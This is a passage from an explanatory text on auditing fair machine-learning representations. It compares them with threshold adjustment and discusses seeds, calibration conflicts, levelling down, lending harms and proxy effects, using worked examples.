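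The tests remain a sample of possible uses. TransFair has only two datasets, and Pouget and colleagues used just one kind of classifier.

### Comparing with threshold adjustment

A representation can pass every test so far and still be a worse choice than giving each group its own cut-off. Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared this kind of threshold adjustment with other methods in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, training about 11,000 models on six datasets. They measured equalized odds, not demographic parity.

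The main experiments used five prediction tasks from the US census, with four racial groups. Each task had 1,000 trained models, covering 20 combinations of fairness method and classifier with 50 random settings each. One of the fairness methods was the 2013 prototype encoder.

Simple comparisons between such models can be unfair to threshold adjustment in two ways. A new method may look better because it started with a more accurate classifier, or because it was allowed a larger remaining gap. Cruz and Hardt dealt with both problems as follows:

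1. Take every trained model and choose the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They call this unprocessing.
2. Pick the single most accurate model that results.
3. Adjust that model's cut-offs to meet each permitted level of unfairness.
4. Compare it with every original model at the same level.

The adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of error. The prototype encoder achieved high fairness but was much less accurate. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method. That training produced better scores, and adjusting the cut-offs was still the best way to use them.

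The experiment covers only tabular data and does not directly show that the same holds for parity. The theory supports the comparison, though, because using a separate cut-off for each group is also the most accurate way to reach parity when the scores are accurate probabilities.

Threshold adjustment needs testing too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied it under a parity constraint to eight sets of predictions, using several kinds of model. The adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05. Either excluding very small groups or choosing the cut-offs on data not used to train the model turned all five failures among the large gaps into improvements. An audit should therefore choose cut-offs on the second part of the data and measure the results on the third.

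Suppose classifiers trained on the representation are 80% accurate with a gap of 0.05, while threshold adjustment gives 84% accuracy with the same gap. If the training programme makes all its own decisions and may lawfully use the group attribute, it should adjust its thresholds. A bureau that cannot control what fifty banks do might accept losing four percentage points of accuracy, but it should report the loss so the regulator can judge whether the protection justifies it.

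### Repeating the tests with different random seeds

A number called the random seed determines a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the records during training, so changing the seed can change the result. Threshold adjustment can also vary between runs because it sometimes uses lotteries. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that identical runs gave different results until the seed for these lotteries was fixed.

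The producer should vary the seed in two ways. Retraining the encoder shows whether the method works reliably. Keeping the encoder fixed and retraining the probes and classifiers shows what different users might do with the representation the producer will release. Pouget and colleagues trained each classifier five times and reported the average accuracy and the largest gap. Reporting the largest gap suits an audit because an average can hide one user whose classifier has a large gap. If five classifiers have gaps of 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.15, the average is 0.07, but one of the five exceeds the limit.

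Five successful runs out of five are still weak evidence, because the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. With 50 successful runs, the limit falls to about 6%. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) used 50 seeds and reported the average and standard deviation of its results. Fifty runs are practical for probes and small classifiers, even when retraining the encoder that often would take too much compute.

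## Checking error rates, calibration and who is harmed

Checking only selection rates does not show which people a rule selects. In the running example, the most accurate rule that takes 35 from each group selects 35 of the 50 qualified blue applicants, all 20 qualified green ones and 15 unqualified green ones. The parity gap is zero, but the groups differ on every measure that uses the label.

| Measure | Blue | Green |
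|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 35% | 35% |
| True-positive rate (share of qualified people selected) | 70% | 100% |
| False-positive rate (share of unqualified people selected) | 0% | 19% |
| Precision (share of selected people who are qualified) | 100% | 57% |
| Share of rejected people who are qualified | 23% | 0% |

A qualified blue applicant has a 30% chance of rejection, while a qualified green applicant is certain of a place.

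### Which criteria can hold together

When base rates differ, a rule can satisfy both equalized odds and parity only if it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues give an example using their 8,000 mortgage applications. In each age group, the bank picks 30% of the people who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. Parity and equalized odds both hold, although a third of experienced workers would repay and only a tenth of young ones. But 660 of the 2,400 people picked would repay, or 27.5%, the same share as among all applicants, so the bank does no better than if it had picked at random.

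Calibration conflicts with parity for a different reason. If scores are calibrated in each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, here 50% for blue and 20% for green. But strong demographic parity requires the two averages to be equal.

A fair representation has the same problem. Suppose an encoder gives code 1 to the 35 people selected from each group above and code 2 to everyone else, which satisfies marginal invariance. Of the 70 people with code 1, 55 are qualified, as are 15 of the 130 with code 2, so a data user who trains a classifier on these codes gets scores of 79% and 12%. Among people who score 79%, all the blue applicants are qualified but only 57% of the green ones are. The average score is 35% in both groups, which is 15 points too low for blue and 15 points too high for green.

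Parity at a single cut-off is easier to combine with calibration. In an earlier example, 40 people in each group had high scores (0.9 in one group and 0.7 in the other), and a shared cut-off of 1/2 gave equal selection rates. Threshold adjustment also leaves calibrated scores calibrated, because it changes only the cut-offs.

| Criteria | Can both hold when base rates differ? |
|---|---|
| Parity and equalized odds | Only if the rule selects qualified and unqualified people equally often |
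| Strong demographic parity and calibration by group | No |
| Parity at one cut-off and calibration by group | Yes, if the selection rates happen to match or each group has its own cut-off |
| Equalized odds at every cut-off and calibration by group | Only if the scores predict perfectly |

Parikh and colleagues note that calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates at one chosen cut-off. They also state that marginal invariance conflicts with equalized odds when there are more than two outcomes, but this is not always true. Suppose half of the blue applicants and half of the green applicants to a course would fail it. Of all blue applicants, 40% would pass and 10% would earn a distinction, compared with 20% and 30% of green applicants. A rule that selects everyone who would not fail satisfies both conditions, because it selects half of each group and treats people with the same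 outcome alike.

### Measuring the conflict

Parikh and colleagues' experiments on probing for group membership also show how large these conflicts are in practice. They covered the five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) and detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They compared ordinary training with encoders that aimed at either marginal or class-conditional invariance. The main encoders were fair normalizing flows.

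They also altered the base rates, using four versions of each tabular dataset: unchanged, with equal base rates, with 50% of the positive cases removed from the group with the lower rate, and with 75% removed from that group. Varying the penalty strength, network size, features and random seed brought the total to 1,800 runs. The X-ray experiments added 60 runs, with half of the women's positive cases removed.

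The table gives average results with half of the positive cases removed. AUROC is the AUC defined earlier, applied here to separating positive from negative labels instead of one group from another. The equalized-odds gap measures how much true-positive and false-positive rates differ between groups. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order.

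| Data | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
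| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high-level job. Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap between men and women, but the equalized-odds gap grew to six times its original size and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. On average, the scores were 22 percentage points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. These errors add up to roughly the difference in base rates, as they do in the example with two codes.

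Much of the lost AUROC came from hiding sex in the whole representation. When Parikh and colleagues equalized only the distribution of a single score, the parity gap was still below 0.01, but AUROC was 0.81. The equalized-odds gap remained large, at 0.26. So a programme that makes one kind of decision could achieve parity here while losing less than half as much AUROC.

#### Where marginal invariance narrowed both gaps

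Marginal invariance also narrowed the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, and it lowered AUROC on the X-rays by only about 0.01. A likely reason is that ordinary training had exaggerated the difference between the groups. In the edema data, the base rates differ by about 0.10, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of about 0.10. The ordinary classifier's gap was 0.15, and removing the excess can reduce both the parity gap and the equalized-odds gap.

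Results at different penalty strengths fit this explanation. For edema, a medium penalty reduced the parity gap to 0.07 and the equalized-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02. The strongest penalty reduced the parity gap to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose again to 0.05. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern. A hospital that wants equal error rates could therefore benefit from a medium penalty but lose part of that benefit by requiring full parity.

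#### How reliable the comparison is

The class-conditional results for tabular data are less reliable than the marginal ones because the paper's main results and appendix disagree. On Adult, the main results give the class-conditional encoder an equalized-odds gap of 0.08, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training, but the individual runs in the appendix have gaps between 0.41 and 0.48. The individual runs also have larger gaps than the main results on the Dutch, credit and COMPAS data. For marginal invariance, the main results and appendix agree.

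The gaps also depend on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues chose cut-offs that separated positive from negative cases well on validation data. With a cut-off of 0.5 on Adult, the marginal encoder's classifier selected very few people, and its equalized-odds gap was 0.06 instead of 0.40. On the Dutch data, the gap was still 0.22, compared with 0.06 for ordinary training.

The paper acknowledges that its encoders hid group membership only approximately, that it tested only classification, and that it simulated the altered base rates. On Communities and Crime, the test set had only 400 records, and the results varied widely between runs.

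#### When base rates change after training

In another test, Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal base rates, then evaluated them on data with increasingly different base rates. At the largest difference, the marginal encoder's parity gap had grown from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional encoder's equalized-odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03, but its parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

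If a disease becomes more common among women but looks the same on their scans, the representations of ill women and of healthy women do not change, so class-conditional invariance still holds. Marginal invariance breaks because the overall distribution for women now includes more ill patients. The simulation kept the records within each label the same by design. If doctors also begin to diagnose women earlier, ill women's scans will change, and either guarantee could fail.

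#### What follows for the choice of encoder

Parikh and colleagues conclude that producers should generally avoid marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal, and they find no reason to prefer it to class-conditional invariance. They allow some exceptions, such as using a weaker penalty or adapting a model to a new population without labels.

A defender of parity can reply that the comparison treats the labels as correct. If the database records qualified green applicants as unqualified, a class-conditional encoder matches them with blue applicants who really are unqualified, and the measured equalized-odds gap is misleading too. This is a better argument for parity in the decisions than for hiding group membership, because Jones and colleagues found that hiding it did little to repair wrong medical labels.

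### Levelling down

A rule can close a gap by making one group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They attribute it to measuring fairness only by the difference between groups, which ignores how well each group does.

In the running example, suppose the programme can identify who is qualified and has not yet decided how many people to admit.

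| Selected from each group | Qualified blue applicants rejected | Unqualified green applicants selected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 35 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

All three options satisfy parity and have the same accuracy, so an audit that checked only parity and accuracy could not distinguish them. But their effects differ greatly when compared with admitting exactly the 50 qualified blue applicants and 20 qualified green ones. Under the first option, 30 blue applicants lose places and no green applicants gain any. Under the last, nobody loses a place and 30 more green applicants get in. Admitting 35 from each group moves 15 places from blue applicants to green ones.

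Mittelstadt and colleagues object to making some people worse off when this isn't needed to help others. Such losses are especially hard to defend in medicine, where worse diagnosis for one group does not improve diagnosis for another. They also argue that levelling down fails to show equal concern for the people affected, stigmatizes them and weakens solidarity. It fails the aims of equality law, and it conflicts with theories of justice that give priority to the worst off or require that everyone have enough. They conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in the decisions that machine learning now supports.

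Their alternative is a minimum selection rate for every group. If the programme must select at least 35% of each group, it can admit 50 blue applicants and 35 green ones. Nobody loses a place, but the programme needs 85 places instead of 70. If it has only 70, it must take 35 from each group, as it would under parity.

The levelling-down objection to parity has less force when places are scarce. With 70 places, rejecting a blue applicant makes room for a green applicant, so the change is a transfer and not levelling down. Supporters of parity can also require a minimum selection rate, which would rule out selecting only 20 from each group. An auditor should therefore report how each group's selection rate changed, as well as the gap between the rates.

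### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

Giving a group more places helps its members only if being selected is good for them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a case where it may not be. In their lending model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. Their simulation used a rise of 75 points and a fall of 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

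75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 2/3.

The bank has more to lose than the borrower, so its break-even point is higher. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, lending is profitable only when p is above 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, a profit-maximizing bank lends only to people whose scores should rise. Under parity, however, the bank may lend to people below the borrower's break-even point.

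Suppose there are 100 green applicants.

| Chance of repaying | Green applicants | Expected change in score for each borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | +7.5 |
| 0.4 | 60 | −60 |

Without a parity requirement, the bank lends to 20 of the 100 applicants. The next table shows what happens if it lends to more, starting with those most likely to repay. The average covers all 100, including those who get no loan, whose scores stay the same.

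| Green applicants who get loans | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 50 | +6 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 80 | −12 |

Some extra lending helps the group. With 50 loans, its average score still rises, but by less than it would have without parity. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. Above 60 loans, the average falls, which they call active harm.

The relative sizes of the groups affect the lending rate the bank chooses. Suppose 80% of blue applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the rest have almost no chance. Once the common rate passes 40%, each extra blue loan earns 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 on average, and each extra green loan loses 4 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 2. If green applicants are less than a fifth of the total, the gains outweigh the losses, and the bank lends to 80% of each group. The loans to the smaller group lower its average score by 12 points, but the bank makes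 them because they are the cheapest way to keep lending to the larger group.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, parity lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was more cautious and parity did not lower the average. Equal opportunity, which equalizes only the true-positive rates, did not lower it in either case. But Liu and colleagues also found settings where equal opportunity does harm and parity helps.

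#### Replies in favour of parity

The model covers a single round of lending and measures a borrower's welfare only by credit score. It also assumes that a refusal does not harm the applicant. It leaves out other benefits of a loan, such as paying for a car that may help someone keep a job even if they later miss a payment.

Liu and colleagues themselves find that parity helps over a wider range of conditions if the bank's scores underestimate green applicants, because the bank then lends them too little without a parity requirement. They also cite Hu and Chen's 2018 model of the labour market, in which imposing parity on temporary jobs leads to fair long-term results in permanent ones.

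In a newer reply, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts the lending model to cover the same people applying again. Accepting someone just below the bank's break-even point costs the bank little at first, and if that person repays, they become a safer customer. A fairer rule can therefore reduce the bank's later losses.

They simulated 500,000 applicants with the same rise and fall in scores, plus a 50-point fall after a rejection. One rule aimed to reduce the rejection rate of whichever group was rejected more often, and it never accepted fewer people from either group. Any small weight on fairness was a poor choice, because a larger weight was at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for at least one of them. The smallest such weight lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the cut-off for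 white applicants unchanged.

The rule that matches demographic parity did worse. It also raised the cut-off for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at some fairness weights, and the lender's later loss was lowest when fairness had no weight. The clear gains therefore came from lending to more Black applicants, without the cuts in lending to white applicants that equal rates can require.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging such a policy by its later accuracy. In an extreme simulation where scores could only fall, as the lender accepted more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and became less likely to repay in future. The lender's measured accuracy then improved because it could correctly reject them.

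### Who gains and loses within a group

Group averages can also hide losses among the people a rule is meant to help. Suppose the training programme is not allowed to use the group attribute. To select more green applicants, it adds 10 points to the test result of everyone from the southern district, where most green applicants live, and raises the pass mark from 70 to 75. Green applicants from other districts who score at least 70 but below 75 now fail, though they would have passed under the old rule.

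| Applicant | District | Test result | Adjusted result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | North | 72 | 72 | Selected | Rejected |
| Green | South | 66 | 76 | Rejected | Selected |
| Blue | North | 72 | 72 | Selected | Rejected |
| Blue | South | 66 | 76 | Rejected | Selected |

Under a policy intended to favour green applicants, the green applicant from the north loses a place and the blue applicant from the south gains one. Separate cut-offs for the two groups would have preserved the order within each group. Zachary Lipton and colleagues made this objection in 2018 to methods that use the group attribute in training but not in decisions. Such methods can reorder people within a group according to proxies, which are features that indicate which group someone probably belongs to.

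One reply is that the proxy may be relevant in itself. If southern schools are worse, a southern applicant who scores 66 may be as able as a northern one who scores 72, and the extra points correct the test for both blue and green applicants. The programme can check this by comparing how often northern and southern students with the same adjusted score finish the course. Another reply is that separate cut-offs may be unlawful, so a policy based on district may be the only one available.

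#### Networks that infer group membership

A neural network can learn to treat groups differently without anyone choosing a proxy for group membership. Menon and Williamson showed that when a rule cannot use the group attribute, the most accurate way to achieve parity is to give each person a cut-off that depends on their probability of belonging to each group. Estimating that probability therefore helps a network equalize selection rates while staying accurate. Michael Lohaus and colleagues argue in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) that networks trained for parity do infer group membership and use it to equalize the rates.

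If the network infers group membership almost perfectly, its decisions resemble those made with a separate cut-off for each group. Its mistakes affect people whose records are unusual for their group, such as green applicants from the north. Deleting the group column does not prevent this, and the result may still amount to disparate treatment. Where the law allows it, using the recorded attribute openly would avoid these mistakes and make the policy easier to inspect.

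An encoder may have to treat similar people differently to achieve marginal invariance, which a producer might defend because it leaves the user's network nothing to infer about group membership. Parikh and colleagues describe the same problem for class-conditional invariance when ill patients in one group tend to be more severely ill.

Suppose 60% of ill men and 30% of ill women have severe disease, and an encoder gives every ill patient either an "urgent" or a "routine" code. Class-conditional invariance requires equal shares of ill men and ill women to get the urgent code. If that share is 45%, at least 15% of ill men have severe disease but a routine code, and at least 15% of ill women have mild disease but an urgent one. A hospital that assigned beds by these codes would delay treatment for some of its sickest men. An equalized-odds audit would find no gap, because its label records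 only whether a patient is ill. To detect the problem, the hospital would have to compare men and women whose disease is equally severe.
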